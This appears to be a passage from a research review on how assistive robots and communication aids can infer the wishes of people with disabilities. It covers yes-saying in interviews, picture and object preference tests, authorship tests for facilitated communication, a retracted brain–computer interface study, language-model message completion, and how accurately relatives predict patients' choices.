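Learning did better on average than either fixed assumption, but its neural network only approximates planning, which lowers its performance. For simulated people who planned perfectly, an exact model with roughly the right assumption earned 98%, while the learning method that used known goals earned 87%. The researchers concluded that, for now, this loss outweighs the benefit of learning. They used 8,000 demonstrations in each test, far more than one person could give a robot at home, and all of them were simulated.

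Known goals could still be useful on a small scale. A robot could ask someone to touch a coloured dot several times and measure how far their hand misses. Because the robot knows what the person is trying to do, it can attribute the misses to tremor rather than preference. This would not work if the person had forgotten the instruction or didn't want to take part.

Fatigue undermines the assumption that people plan the same way across tasks, since someone may reach for the glass in the morning and settle for the cup in the evening. Memory loss and false beliefs can affect how a person acts with one object or in one room but not elsewhere, so what the robot learns in the kitchen may not apply in the bathroom. A person with severe dementia may not plan even "fairly well".

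### Adding other evidence

The remaining option is to find out separately what the person can do. *GRACE* (2025) uses a person's scores on functional assessments to predict how far they can move, so the robot doesn't have to infer this from their choices. In a study where a real robot handed objects to five users, all five ranked GRACE as the most personalised of the methods they tried. It also improved their sense of agency and encouraged them to take a more active physical part in the handovers. The study was small, and it tested handovers rather than whether a robot could infer preferences. But the robot with the cup and the glass has no estimate of the woman's reach. If GRACE predicted that she couldn't reach the shelf, the robot could remove the glass from her choice set and keep its belief at 50%.

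Such an estimate can be wrong on a particular day. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes how fatigue makes it harder to infer users' intentions from the electrical signals of their brains and muscles, which carry little information even after extensive training. Some users can only give a yes-or-no command, for example through a switch. A common approach compares their movements with a list of possible goals. Like the robot's list of cups, this list may not include what the user wants.

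Ordinary behaviour cloning copies each action in a demonstration. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) instead presents a method that also considers similar actions the person could have intended, so the robot can learn an action that nobody demonstrated. The method seems well suited to tremor, where the intended movement is probably close to the actual one. It is less obviously suited to a false belief, because the man at the wrong cupboard may have moved his hand exactly as he intended.

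People can also explain their limits in words. The participants with paralysis in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* had little movement for a robot to learn from, but they could have told it that a shelf was too high.

How useful each approach is depends on the limitation:

| Limitation | Model it by hand | Learn it from data | Ask or measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tremor | Yes, if someone measures it | Yes, across similar tasks | Yes |
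| Fatigue | Only with an estimate of how tired the person is | Poorly, because behaviour changes during the day | Yes, with short questions at a good time |
| Memory loss | Only if the robot knows what the person has forgotten | Poorly, because it may affect only some things | Yes, if the options are in view |
| False belief | Only if the designer thought of that belief | Poorly, for the same reason as memory loss | Only partly, because answers may depend on the belief |

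Armstrong and Mindermann's argument also applies to asking, since an answer is something a person does. To learn from a yes, the robot has to assume that the person understood the question and would have said no if they had wanted something else. If they would have said yes to anything, "no" was not really in their choice set, and a robot that took the yes as a preference would be making the same mistake as with the glass on the shelf.

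## Yes-or-no questions and people with intellectual disabilities

Researchers call saying yes whatever the question "acquiescence". Much of the work on it concerns people with intellectual disabilities, who have an IQ below 70 and difficulties with social and everyday skills that began before adulthood. In the early 1980s, Sigelman and colleagues asked such people pairs of questions with opposite meanings, and some said yes to both. *Questioning the answer* (Pilnick, Clegg and colleagues, 2010) describes how many researchers have since believed that people with intellectual disabilities tend to agree when in doubt.

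Interviewers still rely on yes-or-no questions because people with intellectual disabilities answer them more often than open ones. These questions also suit robots because a person can answer with a nod or the press of a switch.

### How often people contradict themselves

Rubin (1995), in *Wording formats and biases in interview responses by adults with mental retardation*, interviewed 115 adults in the American Midwest and varied the wording of the questions independently of their topic. The topics included things people usually like, such as home and friends, and things they usually dislike, such as prison and physical pain. The questions asked for a yes or no, a choice between two answers, or a choice among several, with or without drawings of happy and sad faces.

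Across three pairs of yes-or-no questions, 85% of the participants contradicted themselves at least once, so at least 28% of all the pairs produced a contradiction. Some of these contradictions may have come from people who said no to everything, so the figures don't measure yes-saying alone.

When questions offered a choice of answers, half of the participants showed an echo effect, repeating words they had just heard. Multiple-choice questions with five drawn faces produced the most accurate answers and the highest response rate.

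### What the interviewer contributes

Rapley and Antaki (1996), in *A conversation analysis of the acquiescence of people with learning disabilities*, studied quality-of-life interviews and argued that the interviewers had helped create the apparent acquiescence. ("Learning disabilities" is the usual British term for intellectual disabilities.) Interviewers reworded their questions and kept pressing until they got an answer they could use. Some people then changed their answers, which Rapley and Antaki call pseudo-acquiescence, while others stuck to what they had said.

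Pilnick and colleagues retell an example from Rapley's later work, in which a woman called Anne answered "no" to a survey question. The form allowed only "never", "sometimes" or "usually". Anne kept her answer when the interviewer asked "never?" and again when the interviewer offered "sometimes". She changed it only after the interviewer added "or usually". She may have given in, or realised that the form required one of those three words. A feeding robot that recognises only "continue" and "stop" could put the same pressure on someone who answers "it's nice".

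Two yes answers can also seem to contradict each other when they don't. *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* describes a man who had just explained that staff chose his clothes every morning. When the interviewer asked if he was happy with that, he said he was quite happy. When asked if he would rather pick his own clothes, he said he would. The interviewer suggests that he may have missed the words "with that" and answered only that he was happy in general. He may also have meant both answers, because someone can be content with one arrangement and still prefer another. A robot that discarded both answers as contradictory would lose his preference for picking his own clothes.

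In a 2002 review of acquiescence, Finlay and Lyons argued that people may say yes because a question is too long or complicated, or because they don't know the answer and want to hide it. One participant in the interview study answered clearly that he didn't know what a character in a picture story should do. The interviewer then asked whether the character could go with a stranger to listen to music, and the participant said yes. When the interviewer asked, "Or should he not go?", he replied, "Not go."

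Pilnick and colleagues recorded eight meetings in England about what young people would do after leaving special school. Most of the questions were open, but they caused similar trouble. A teacher asked a young woman called Sally what she wanted to do and suggested painting, and Sally accepted. The teacher then asked almost the same question, and Sally repeated her answer and pointed to the picture. It became clear only later that the teacher meant things Sally had already done at college, where she had not yet painted. Someone who heard only the end of this exchange might conclude that Sally had given an unreliable answer.

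When a teacher raised fencing as something that another young person, Alec, was good at, Alec signalled that he didn't like it. The teacher replied that Alec was quite good at it and that it was a bit early in the morning to be thinking, and fencing stayed on the list of possibilities. After Alec had left the room, his teacher and his mother used his supposed unreliability as a reason to discount some of his answers and keep open options he had rejected.

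Interviewers can also nudge people towards the answers they would like to hear. Antaki, Young and Finlay (2002), in *Shaping clients' answers*, studied five interviews in which care staff without interview training used a 42-item questionnaire to ask people about the quality of the services they received. The researchers concluded that the staff's departures from neutral questioning had arguably prompted "better" answers. They also acknowledged that reading out every question word for word can seem robotic and insensitive, but that adapting the questions makes the answers harder to compare. A robot can keep its wording constant, but it may fail to notice that someone hasn't understood.

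The conversation studies are good evidence that questioning can produce a misleading answer, because they follow the exchange turn by turn. With only five interviews or eight meetings, they are too small to establish how often this happens. Rubin's much larger sample shows that contradictions are common, but counting them doesn't show what each person thought the question meant. The two sides disagree less than it may seem, since Rubin also found that whether people said they were satisfied depended on the wording as well as the topic.

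The evidence fits the view that yes-saying depends on the question better than the view that it is a fixed trait, although some people may still say yes more readily than others across many questions. If so, a robot could not rely on measuring yes-saying once for each person and correcting for it from then on, because a correction that works for "Do you want a drink?" may fail for "Shall I come closer?" Asking again could also make the problem worse.

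### What one yes is worth

Suppose the robot is 70% sure that a woman wants to continue her meal, and it asks, "Do you want to continue?" She always says yes when yes is true, but she also says yes 60% of the time when it is false. If she says yes, the probability that she wants to continue is

0.7 × 1 / (0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.80

Her yes raised the robot's belief by only ten percentage points. A robot that assumed her answers were right 90% of the time, as in the earlier example about the value of a question, would put the probability at 95%. A no would be much more informative, because she never says no when the true answer is yes. The robot could stop asking after a no.

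After a yes, the robot can ask the reversed question, "Do you want to stop?" The table shows how likely each pair of answers is and what the robot should infer from it.

| "Continue?" and "Stop?" | If she wants to continue | If she wants to stop | Belief that she wants to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Yes, no | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| No, yes | 0% | 40% | 0% |

She is equally likely to say yes twice whatever she wants, so after two yeses the robot's estimate returns to the 70% it started with. If she says yes and then no, the robot knows what she wants. So the second question lets the robot detect when her first yes was uninformative.

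Asking the opposite question helps even if the robot is wrong about how reliable her answers are. The robot that assumes 90% accuracy would treat the second yes as evidence against the first, and the two would cancel out, leaving its belief that she wants to continue at 70% as well. It would also expect her to say yes to both questions only 9% of the time, so if she does so at most meals, it has good reason to revise its assumption. If it instead asked "Do you want to continue?" again, a second yes would raise its belief from 95% to more than 99%.

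The second question is worth her effort only if the robot needs to be more than 70% sure before it continues. If it needs to be 75% sure, it would continue after one yes but hold back after a yes to both questions. If it needs to be 90% sure, it would continue only after a yes to the first question and a no to the second.

The reversed question detects acquiescence but doesn't prevent it. *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items* makes this objection to questionnaires that mix statements with their opposites. Someone who agrees that they are both "tired" and "fit" gives answers the researcher can't interpret. Such answers are wasted in a survey, but they are useful to a robot because they show that it still has to find out what the person wants some other way, or do whatever is safest in the meantime.

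The method also requires two questions that are opposites. "Do you want to stop?" could mean pausing to chew or ending the meal, so a woman who wants a short rest could truthfully say yes to both questions. She may also hear the second question as a sign that her first answer was wrong, as Anne may have done. "Do you want another bite now?" and "Have you finished eating?" are clearer, but she could answer no to both if she is still chewing. The robot should then wait and not count her answers as a mistake.

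The wording should be simple as well. The interviewer in *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* replaced questions containing "not" with plainly negative ones, such as "Do you hate broccoli?" This felt harsh, but it was easier to understand than "Do you not like broccoli?" The interviewer also reworded questions and swapped the order of the two options to check whether people were just choosing the last one. A robot could do the same with "Do you want to stop or carry on?" If a person answers "carry on" and then, with the order reversed, "stop", they are probably repeating the last thing they heard.

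The robot would still need a way to get the 60% figure. It could ask questions it already knows the answer to, such as holding up a spoon and asking whether it is a hat. But such questions resemble a test, and Rapley and Antaki blame test settings for many apparent cases of acquiescence. An adult may also find the questions insulting, or say yes as a joke. Her answers may not predict how she responds when she is tired of eating and doesn't want to disappoint anyone.

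### Open questions

An open question doesn't suggest an answer for the person to agree with. In *Narrative Practice in Investigative Interviews of Individuals With Intellectual Disability*, Yi (2025) tested open questions with 48 adults with intellectual disabilities in South Korea. Each participant put on a cowboy costume and had their photograph taken. Two to three hours later, an interviewer asked them seven open questions about the event, seven specific ones and seven misleading ones. Yi used video recordings to check which details were right.

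Open questions produced the most accurate details and an average of 4.9 inaccurate ones, compared with 9.5 for specific questions and 10.5 for misleading questions. The specific questions included other types besides yes-or-no questions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a yes or no.

Yi also tested the effect of practice. Before the main interview, one group answered ten open questions about their weekend and the other answered ten specific ones. Those who practised with open questions later gave 27 accurate details on average, compared with 17 for the others, and both groups gave about eight inaccurate details.

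These averages leave out six people who said little or nothing during practice. Five were among the 26 people in the open-question group, and one was among the 28 in the other group. If all six had been included and had given no accurate details, the averages would have been about 22 and 16. Practice may still have helped, but some people seem to say little or nothing when asked open questions. Yi acknowledges this limitation and doubts that the method would work for people with severe disabilities.

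Remembering a photograph is also different from stating a wish. A memory can be checked against the photograph, but no video recording can show whether a woman was right to say that she wanted her soup later. Open questions about preferences may also avoid suggesting an answer, but the experiment does not measure how accurate replies to them would be.

The interviewer in the earlier study adapted to each person, asking fewer open questions when someone found them hard. One woman could not easily say how she might show a boyfriend that she loved him, so the interviewer offered one possibility at a time. She said a loud yes to holding hands, spending time together, cuddling and kissing. She said no to sex, and stopped smiling and nodding. That no made her earlier yeses more believable, because it showed that she would refuse something she didn't want. If someone said only yes or no, without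 adding detail or a supporting gesture or expression, the researcher generally left the answer out of the analysis. A feeding robot that gets only a yes could wait for a second sign, such as the person leaning towards the spoon, before giving the bite.

### Pictures people can sort

Pictures let people answer without finding the words or remembering a list of options. In interviews with 29 adults, the same interviewer showed 36 picture cards to go with 23 groups of questions. One card had 14 pictures of leisure activities and settings, including a beach, a pub and someone walking a dog. Some people hardly looked at the cards. One woman, who seemed to struggle to find words on her own, went through the pictures, pointing and saying which activities she liked or disliked.

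Talking Mats is a structured method for this kind of sorting. The interviewer hands over one picture at a time, and the person places it on a mat under a symbol for liking, disliking or being unsure. Earlier answers stay in view, so the person can move a picture after seeing it next to the others. *The effectiveness of the Talking Mats framework in helping people with dementia to express their views on well-being* (Murphy, Gray and colleagues, 2010) compared the method with ordinary and structured conversation, and found that it helped people with dementia to understand the questions and keep to the subject. The researchers had no independent record of what people wanted, so the study is stronger evidence that the mats improved conversations than that the placements matched what people wanted.

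The mat can help someone who says yes to everything, because liking and disliking take the same movement. But the person could still answer out of habit, by putting every picture under "like" or always using the side of the mat nearest their stronger hand. The interviewer can check for this by swapping the symbols round or including something the person is known to dislike.

A picture can also mean something different to the person than to the interviewer. When *Successful interviews with people with intellectual disability* used a picture of a man opening an oven, several people thought it showed something dangerous. If one of them put it under "dislike", a robot might conclude that they didn't want to cook, when they only meant that ovens are hot.

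Whoever prepares the pictures also decides what the person can talk about. Roberts and Abery (2023), in *A person-centered approach to home and community-based services outcome measurement*, describe a similar problem with questionnaires about disability services. They cite a review of 140 such measures in which only 36% of the questions were person-centred. For example, a questionnaire may count having more friends as a better result, although some people are happy with a few close ones. A robot whose cards show only foods could learn a lot about which foods a woman likes without finding out that she would rather eat later, or with someone else.

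### Offering the things themselves

Some people cannot use pictures or don't connect them with real objects. In systematic preference assessment, a carer offers these people the objects themselves. In the paired version, the carer puts two items within reach and records which one the person approaches, for example by reaching for it or touching it. The carer repeats this until every item has been paired with every other, then ranks the items by how often the person approached them.

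Six foods make 15 pairs. If the carer presents each pair twice and swaps the sides the second time, each food appears ten times in 30 offers. A woman who approaches yoghurt nine times and banana three times probably prefers yoghurt. If she always reaches to the right, every food scores five out of ten, and the carer learns nothing about her taste. Swapping the sides, like reversing a question, exposes a habit that the carer could otherwise mistake for a preference. She also has to be able to see and reach both foods, or the carer will repeat the mistake with the cup and the glass from the previous section.

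Green, Reid and colleagues (1988), in *Identifying Reinforcers for Persons with Profound Handicaps*, compared this kind of observation with the opinions of staff. They presented items to people with profound disabilities, recorded which ones they approached, and asked staff to rank the same items. The two rankings did not match. The researchers then tested the items as rewards. Items that people had consistently approached usually worked, but items that only the staff had ranked highly did not.

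If staff and observation differ, either could be wrong, since a person might reach for something out of curiosity. Making an effort to get the item again is separate evidence that the person likes it, and in the second step this evidence supported the observations. The study covers a small number of people and simple items, so it doesn't show that staff are poor judges of everything. (A later section looks at how well relatives predict choices about medical treatment.) Staff may also know things that a session with a tray of objects would miss. At the meeting about Adam, a young man with almost no speech, the professional coordinating his move to adult services looked through photographs of his activities and remarked that someone meeting him for the first time wouldn't know that he enjoyed all of them.

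A robot arm could easily carry out such an assessment, since it can put down two cups, swap them and keep count. It could then rank the available items by the woman's preference, but she might want none of them. Taking yoghurt over banana doesn't mean that she is hungry, so the carer or the robot also has to offer each item on its own and record when she leaves it alone. Her choices also apply only to that day, since she may reach for the banana if she has just eaten three pots of yoghurt.

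Offering a choice between objects also requires the objects to be present. A carer can put tea and juice on a table, but can't present a quieter dining room, a different carer or the chance to live somewhere else in the same way. Letting the person try each option extends the method a little. For example, a carer could serve lunch in two rooms on alternate days and see where the person stays longer. This is slow, and impossible for choices that the person can't undo. Pictures can represent some absent things, but the person has to understand that a picture stands for something that could happen, and perhaps that it would last for years.

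Alec could speak in short phrases, and he told the meeting several times that he wanted to join the police. The professionals suggested making sandwiches, which he refused. They said that joining the police would be very difficult and that he would have to do other things first, but nobody told him plainly that the police were unlikely to take him, so he kept bringing it up. He could not have expressed this wish by choosing between objects, and he could have done so with pictures only if somebody had thought to include one of a police officer.

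## Messages credited to people who may not have sent them

Some people cannot speak, sort pictures or reach for a cup, so a helper or a machine has to turn smaller signals, such as a faint hand movement or a change in the brain, into words. The helper or machine can end up supplying the words instead, which is easy to miss because an invented message may read just like a real one.

### Typing with a supported hand

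In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand or arm of a disabled person who is typing or pointing at letters. *Perspective*, an article that defends the method, describes the facilitator's job as steadying the person's movements, restraining impulsive typing and giving emotional support. The facilitator is supposed to withdraw the physical support as the person gets better at typing.

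Facilitated communication attracted great interest because people with autism or severe intellectual disabilities seemed to reveal abilities nobody had suspected. Some of the messages had serious consequences. According to *Evidence of Authorship on Messages in Facilitated Communication*, a court allowed a girl with cerebral palsy to leave her institution and go to school after she apparently asked to do so through a facilitator. In the United States, several typed messages contained accusations of sexual abuse.

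In 1993, Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues tested who was choosing the words in facilitated communication (FC). *Do Critics of FC "Presume Lack of Competence"?*, an account by opponents of the method, points out that the researchers had expected to find at least some evidence that the messages were genuine. They used a T-shaped screen to show one picture to the typist and a different one to the facilitator, as Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi describe in *Authorship in Facilitated Communication*. The typist then named the picture with the facilitator's support.

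| What the facilitator saw | If the typist chooses the word | If the facilitator does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same picture | Correct | Correct | The only condition with correct answers |
| A different picture | Names the typist's picture | Names the facilitator's picture | Any word that matched a picture matched the facilitator's |
| No picture | Correct | Wrong or blank | No correct answers |

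The most informative trials are those in which the typist and the facilitator see different pictures. Suppose the typist sees a cup, the facilitator sees a hat, and the typed word is "hat". Nerves or trouble finding words might explain a blank page or a misspelt "cup", but they can't explain how the typist could have named something only the facilitator saw.

Other researchers used earphones or blindfolds to keep information from the facilitator. Some used message passing. Someone shows or tells the typist something while the facilitator is out of the room, and the facilitator then returns and helps the typist write about it. Message passing is closer to ordinary conversation than naming pictures is, but in many such studies typists still failed when the facilitator lacked the information.

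Facilitators are usually sincere. Saloviita and colleagues cite reports that facilitators seem unaware of writing the messages and are surprised by evidence that they did. People can guide someone's hand with small movements they don't notice making, so a facilitator's honest assurance can't replace a test of who wrote the message.

The American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA) bases its 2018 position on two systematic reviews. A committee of the International Society for Augmentative and Alternative Communication wrote one, *Facilitated Communication and Authorship*, and the other updated it to 2018. In *Facilitated Communication*, ASHA concludes that the reviews show a lack of sound evidence for the method and a great deal of evidence that facilitators write the messages, and it says that nobody should use the method. *Whose Voice Is It?*, a guide by critics, reports that the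 American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities warned in 2026 that the method may take away people's own voices.

The Autistic Self Advocacy Network (ASAN) objects that ASHA relied on "incomplete and absent evidence", did not develop its position with self-advocates, and put non-speaking people's right to communicate at risk. The objection about absent evidence is stronger for the rapid prompting method, in which a helper typically holds up a letter board and prompts the person to point, than for facilitated communication. ASHA's *Rapid Prompting Method* acknowledges that no study had tested who writes those messages, whereas researchers had run such tests for facilitated communication. ASHA's statement does not apply to people who type without a facilitator's influence. A failed test shows where the messages came from but doesn't show that the typist has nothing to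 say, so anyone who gives up the method still needs another way to communicate.

Writing style is weak evidence of who decides what a message says. Some supporters look for evidence in the text, and *Individuals with developmental disabilities make their own stylistic contributions to text* (2023) argues that typists add their own style to what they write with physical support. But a facilitator who works with two people may write differently for each of them without realising it.

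### Answers read from blood flow

The second episode involved a brain–computer interface rather than a helper's hand. *Brain–Computer Interface–Based Communication in the Completely Locked-In State* (Chaudhary, Xia and colleagues, 2017) reported that four people with advanced ALS could answer yes or no by thought. ALS (amyotrophic lateral sclerosis) gradually destroys muscle control. Two of the people were completely locked in, meaning they could no longer communicate even with their eyes, and the other two were nearly so.

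For each person, the researchers and family wrote at least 200 statements that the family knew to be true or false, in pairs such as "You were born in Berlin" and "You were born in Paris". They also wrote 40 open statements, such as "You have back pain". In each session, the person heard 20 recorded statements and thought "ja" or "nein" for 15 seconds after each one, while light sensors on the head measured blood oxygen in the brain. Software used the sessions with known answers to learn which pattern meant yes and which meant no.

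This design was sensible because half of the known statements were true, so software that always answered yes would be right only 50% of the time. The paper reported that more than 70% of answers were correct. In sessions where the computer announced how it had classified each answer, the averages for three of the patients were between 76% and 79%.

However, a table in the paper shows that those averages include only days when accuracy was above the limit for chance. For one woman, those days covered 80 of 160 statements. Leaving out bad days would raise the average even if the software were guessing, although guessing should have produced only a few good days. The averages also include open questions, whose answers the researchers could judge only by signs such as consistency, an open wound that made pain likely, or the family's opinion.

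### What seven right answers out of ten are worth

An accuracy of 70% can easily be luck if there are only a few answers. There are 2^10 = 1,024 equally likely ways to guess ten yes-or-no answers. Of these, 120 get exactly seven right, 45 get eight, 10 get nine and one gets all ten. The chance of guessing at least seven correctly is therefore 176/1,024, or about 17%.

| Right answers | Chance of doing at least this well by guessing |
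|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 17% |
| 14 of 20 | 6% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.004%, or less than once in 10,000 tests |

The 2017 paper proposed that if a patient gives the same answer to an open question seven times out of ten, "we can be sufficiently certain" of it, provided the questioning continues over a long period. But since nobody knows the right answer to an open question, either seven yeses or seven noes would count, and random output would pass this test 34% of the time. The paper also says that when answers drifted towards five yeses and five noes, the questions were reworded. If a family tried three wordings, random output would pass at least once 72% of the time. The family could create a clear answer by asking again, like the interviewers who kept pressing until they got an answer they could use.

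Suppose the software is right 70% of the time, and a carer has no idea whether a woman wants her bed raised. If the software reports a yes, the probability that she wants it raised rises only from 50% to 70%. Seven yeses and three noes would raise it to 97%, but only if the errors were independent. A woman who is drowsy or has misunderstood the question might produce the same wrong answer repeatedly. Ten answers would also take about four and a half minutes at the pace of the 2017 sessions.

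### The reanalysis and the retraction

*Questioning the evidence for BCI-based communication in the complete locked-in state* (Spüler, 2019) reanalysed the published data and found an accuracy of 49.4%, which is what guessing would produce. Accuracy was not significantly above chance on any of the 42 days. Spüler could not repeat the original analysis exactly, because the paper left out some details and the researchers had not released all the data. In *Thought-based interaction*, a commentary on the dispute, Scherer (2019) wrote that a difference in one setting of the learning software was probably a main reason the two results differed.

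Spüler also found a clear error in the statistical test that compared the brain's responses to true and false statements. The researchers had averaged the signal over all sessions and then treated the 20 measuring channels as separate pieces of evidence, although they all recorded the same head at the same time. Twenty thermometers in one room may all show that Monday was warmer than Tuesday, but this doesn't show that Mondays are usually warmer. To check the test, Spüler assigned the labels "yes" and "no" at random. A sound test should then show no difference, but this one showed a significant difference in all ten random versions.

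The German Research Foundation (DFG), which had funded the work, found scientific misconduct. According to DFG's *Scientific Misconduct* (2019), the researchers had claimed to film all the examinations but had not, and had left out a lot of data without saying so. The DFG barred Niels Birbaumer, the senior researcher, from applying for its grants for five years and Ujwal Chaudhary for three. The journal retracted the paper in December 2019. According to its notice, *Retraction* (2019), the authors refused to sign the notice and stood by their data and conclusions. Birbaumer went to court, and the sanctions ended on 1 January 2023 under a settlement described by DFG (2022). Both sides agreed that the DFG had followed its procedures, but the court made no final ruling on the facts.

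The DFG did not judge whether answers can be read from blood flow in the brain. A study of healthy people suggests that they can, but not very well. In *Brain-Based Binary Communication Using Spatiotemporal Features of fNIRS Responses*, 18 volunteers imagined drawing for yes and finding their way around for no. They answered each of six questions five times. By combining the five attempts, the researchers identified 67% of the answers correctly on average, or four of six. That is too accurate to be luck across the whole group, but for any one person, guessing would get at least four of six right about a third of the time.

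### Sentences from an implant

In *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient*, Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues (2022), again including Birbaumer, reported much stronger evidence from one man with ALS. Surgeons placed two sets of 64 electrodes in his brain. He had consented to the operation while he could still communicate by moving his eyes, and a judge had visited him before approving it.

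At first, the researchers asked him to imagine moving his hand, tongue or foot, but found no consistent signal. About three months after the operation, they began turning the activity of a few brain cells into a tone that he could hear. He learned to raise the tone for yes and lower it for no. A computerised voice then read out groups of letters and single letters for him to choose from. According to *Brain Function, Learning, and Role of Feedback in Complete Paralysis* (2024), he had to make each choice twice, once to select and once to confirm.

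Before he spelled, the computer played a high or low tone and he had to match it. Each tone had a known correct answer, so the computer could score his response without interpreting what he meant. In the rounds directly before spelling, he matched 4,936 of 5,700 tones, or 86.6%. This figure probably overstates his usual performance, because good rounds were more likely to lead to spelling. Even so, luck can't explain his results. Assuming 20 tones in each round, guessing would reach 80% in only about seven of the 1,176 practice rounds, and he reached it in more than 200.

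On the first three days of spelling, he correctly copied his own name and those of his wife and son. Picking at random from the software's 30 symbols would produce a given five-letter name about once in 24 million attempts. In later messages, he asked for goulash soup and for a higher headrest when he had visitors, and he asked his son to watch a Robin Hood film with him.

The messages are weaker evidence than the tones. Three of the paper's authors rated whether the messages were intelligible, and the family or an experimenter sometimes had to work out what a misspelt phrase meant. The patient produced intelligible text on 44 of the 107 days he tried, at about one character per minute. He was the only patient in the study, and the researchers acknowledge that more sensitive measurements might have found some remaining muscle control. That would weaken the claim that he was completely locked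 in, but it would not affect whether he wrote the messages.

Newer implants are much faster in people who have kept more movement. In *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis* (2024), a man with ALS and very unclear speech tried to say sentences aloud, and an implant turned his brain activity into text. With a vocabulary of 125,000 words, accuracy reached 97.5% and stayed there beyond eight months. The researchers could check the text against sentences they had asked him to say, and he also used the system for his own conversations. *Current status and future prospects of brain–computer interfaces*, a 2026 review, describes another person with late-stage ALS who used an implant independently at home for about seven years. Neither result shows how well someone who is completely locked in could use such a system.

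### A test for robots and interfaces

A robot that acts on messages like these could use the same kind of test. Someone shows a red or green card, out of sight of the helper and the robot, to the care recipient, who then reports its colour through the interface. The test should use enough cards, in random order, to rule out luck. The researchers should decide in advance which sessions count, test the software on answers it was not trained on, and check that its apparent accuracy disappears when they shuffle the answers.

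Passing shows that the person can send a message through the interface. As with the known-answer questions in the previous section, it doesn't show that they will answer questions about their wishes as reliably, so a robot should treat the measured accuracy as an upper estimate when it asks harder questions.

### When software finishes the sentence

Software can also write too much of a message for someone who has good control of a communication aid. *A 20-Questions-Based Binary Spelling Interface for Communication Systems* (Tonin, Birbaumer and Chaudhary, 2018) describes a program meant for people whose yes-or-no answers were only 70% accurate, the figure from the paper that was later retracted. That accuracy is too low for ordinary spelling, so the program uses a series of answers to estimate the whole statement the person has in mind, as in the game of twenty questions. If the answers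 were random, such a program could still produce a sensible statement, unless it had a way to report that the answers did not identify one.

Language models can complete messages much more fluently. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2023) describes SpeakFaster, a system that expands heavily abbreviated text into phrases. Two people with ALS who typed with their eyes wrote 29 to 60% faster with it than with conventional methods. This is a large benefit for someone who struggles to keep up with a conversation. But abbreviations can be ambiguous. The letters "idwt" could stand for "I do want tea" or "I don't want tea", and the model has to rely on context to determine which to offer first.

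The user can reject a wrong suggestion, but retyping the message takes time and effort. Suppose the first suggestion is right 70% of the time, and a tired user accepts all the right ones and half of the wrong ones. The software then records an 85% acceptance rate, but 18% of the accepted messages are wrong. A robot that treated acceptance as proof of what the user meant would act on the wrong messages too.

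The context can also come from someone else. *Aging Up AAC* (2024) describes communication aids that pick up the other person's speech and use it to improve predictions. If a carer asks, "Are you enjoying the soup?", the aid may put a sentence about enjoying the soup at the top of its suggestions. The carer would then influence the message without touching the user's hand and, like a facilitator, might not realise it.

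*Aging Up AAC* reports that users of communication aids are enthusiastic about language models but worry about "undermining autonomy". *I, Robot?* (2025), an autoethnography (a study of the researchers' own experience), found that personalising a communication aid's language model affects both people's control over their words and how the aid represents their identity. It also cites an earlier study in which some users were willing to give up some authorship for speed when time was short, while others worried that their messages would be less authentic or that the AI would change how they saw themselves. These studies are evidence of what concerns users, but they don't measure how often a finished message differs from what someone meant.

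The 1993 picture test suggests a way to measure this. A researcher could give the user a card that says "ask for tea" when the aid's records and the conversation so far suggest coffee. If the aid often produces requests for coffee and the user lets them through, the software is contributing too much of the message. The researcher could also feed the aid random keystrokes. If it turns them into fluent requests in the user's usual style, neither fluency nor a familiar style is good evidence that the user wrote a message. An aid that has learned from years of the user's messages could easily fool relatives.

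Rephrasing is harder to test because it may keep the main point of a message but lose something else. If a woman types "spose so" when a feeding robot offers another bite, a language model might turn it into "Yes, please". She might accept this because it is polite and close enough. The robot should keep both versions, because only her original words show that she was reluctant.

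## Relatives and statistical models as a check on a patient's wishes

When a woman's own answers are missing or hard to trust, a robot or a carer can ask her daughter what her mother would want. Doctors do the same when a patient cannot decide about treatment, and the relative they ask acts as the patient's surrogate. A surrogate usually has to name the choice the patient would have made, under legal standards described in a later section. Medical researchers have tested how well surrogates do this, and their results suggest how far a robot should trust a relative.

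### How often relatives are right

In the usual test, a patient who can still make decisions imagines a situation in which she could not, such as a coma after a stroke, and says whether she would want a treatment such as resuscitation. Her surrogate then predicts her answer without hearing it. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies, which covered 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Bravo, Arcand and colleagues (2012), in *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults*, report from the same review that surrogates were right 79% of the time in scenarios about the patient's current health and 58% of the time in scenarios about dementia. If a robot thought a patient was equally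 likely to want or refuse a treatment, and her daughter's predictions were right 58% of the time, the daughter's answer would raise the robot's confidence in that answer only from 50% to 58%.

These studies measure whether surrogates know what patients say while they can still speak for themselves. They cannot show whether surrogates know what patients want once they are too ill to say, because nobody can check. Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates do worse in real decisions, when they are grieving and have to take in medical facts quickly. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so a daughter may remember her mother's words correctly and still be wrong about what her mother wants now. More than 90% of the scenarios in the surrogate studies concerned treatment to keep the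 patient alive, so the 68% figure is weak evidence about everyday choices such as which soup to eat or how fast a spoon should move. However, staff did poorly at predicting everyday likes in the study of people with profound disabilities described earlier.

Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, reviewed 34 articles, 26 of which examined how well surrogates knew the wishes of people with dementia or of people who imagined having it. The median accuracy was 71%, and about half of the studies reported between 64% and 75%. This doesn't show that surrogates have improved since the earlier review, because the median pools studies that asked about different things. The highest figure, 100%, came from eight pairs in which the surrogate had watched a video of someone with advanced dementia. Of the six surrogates who had only heard a description,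 two (33%) were right.

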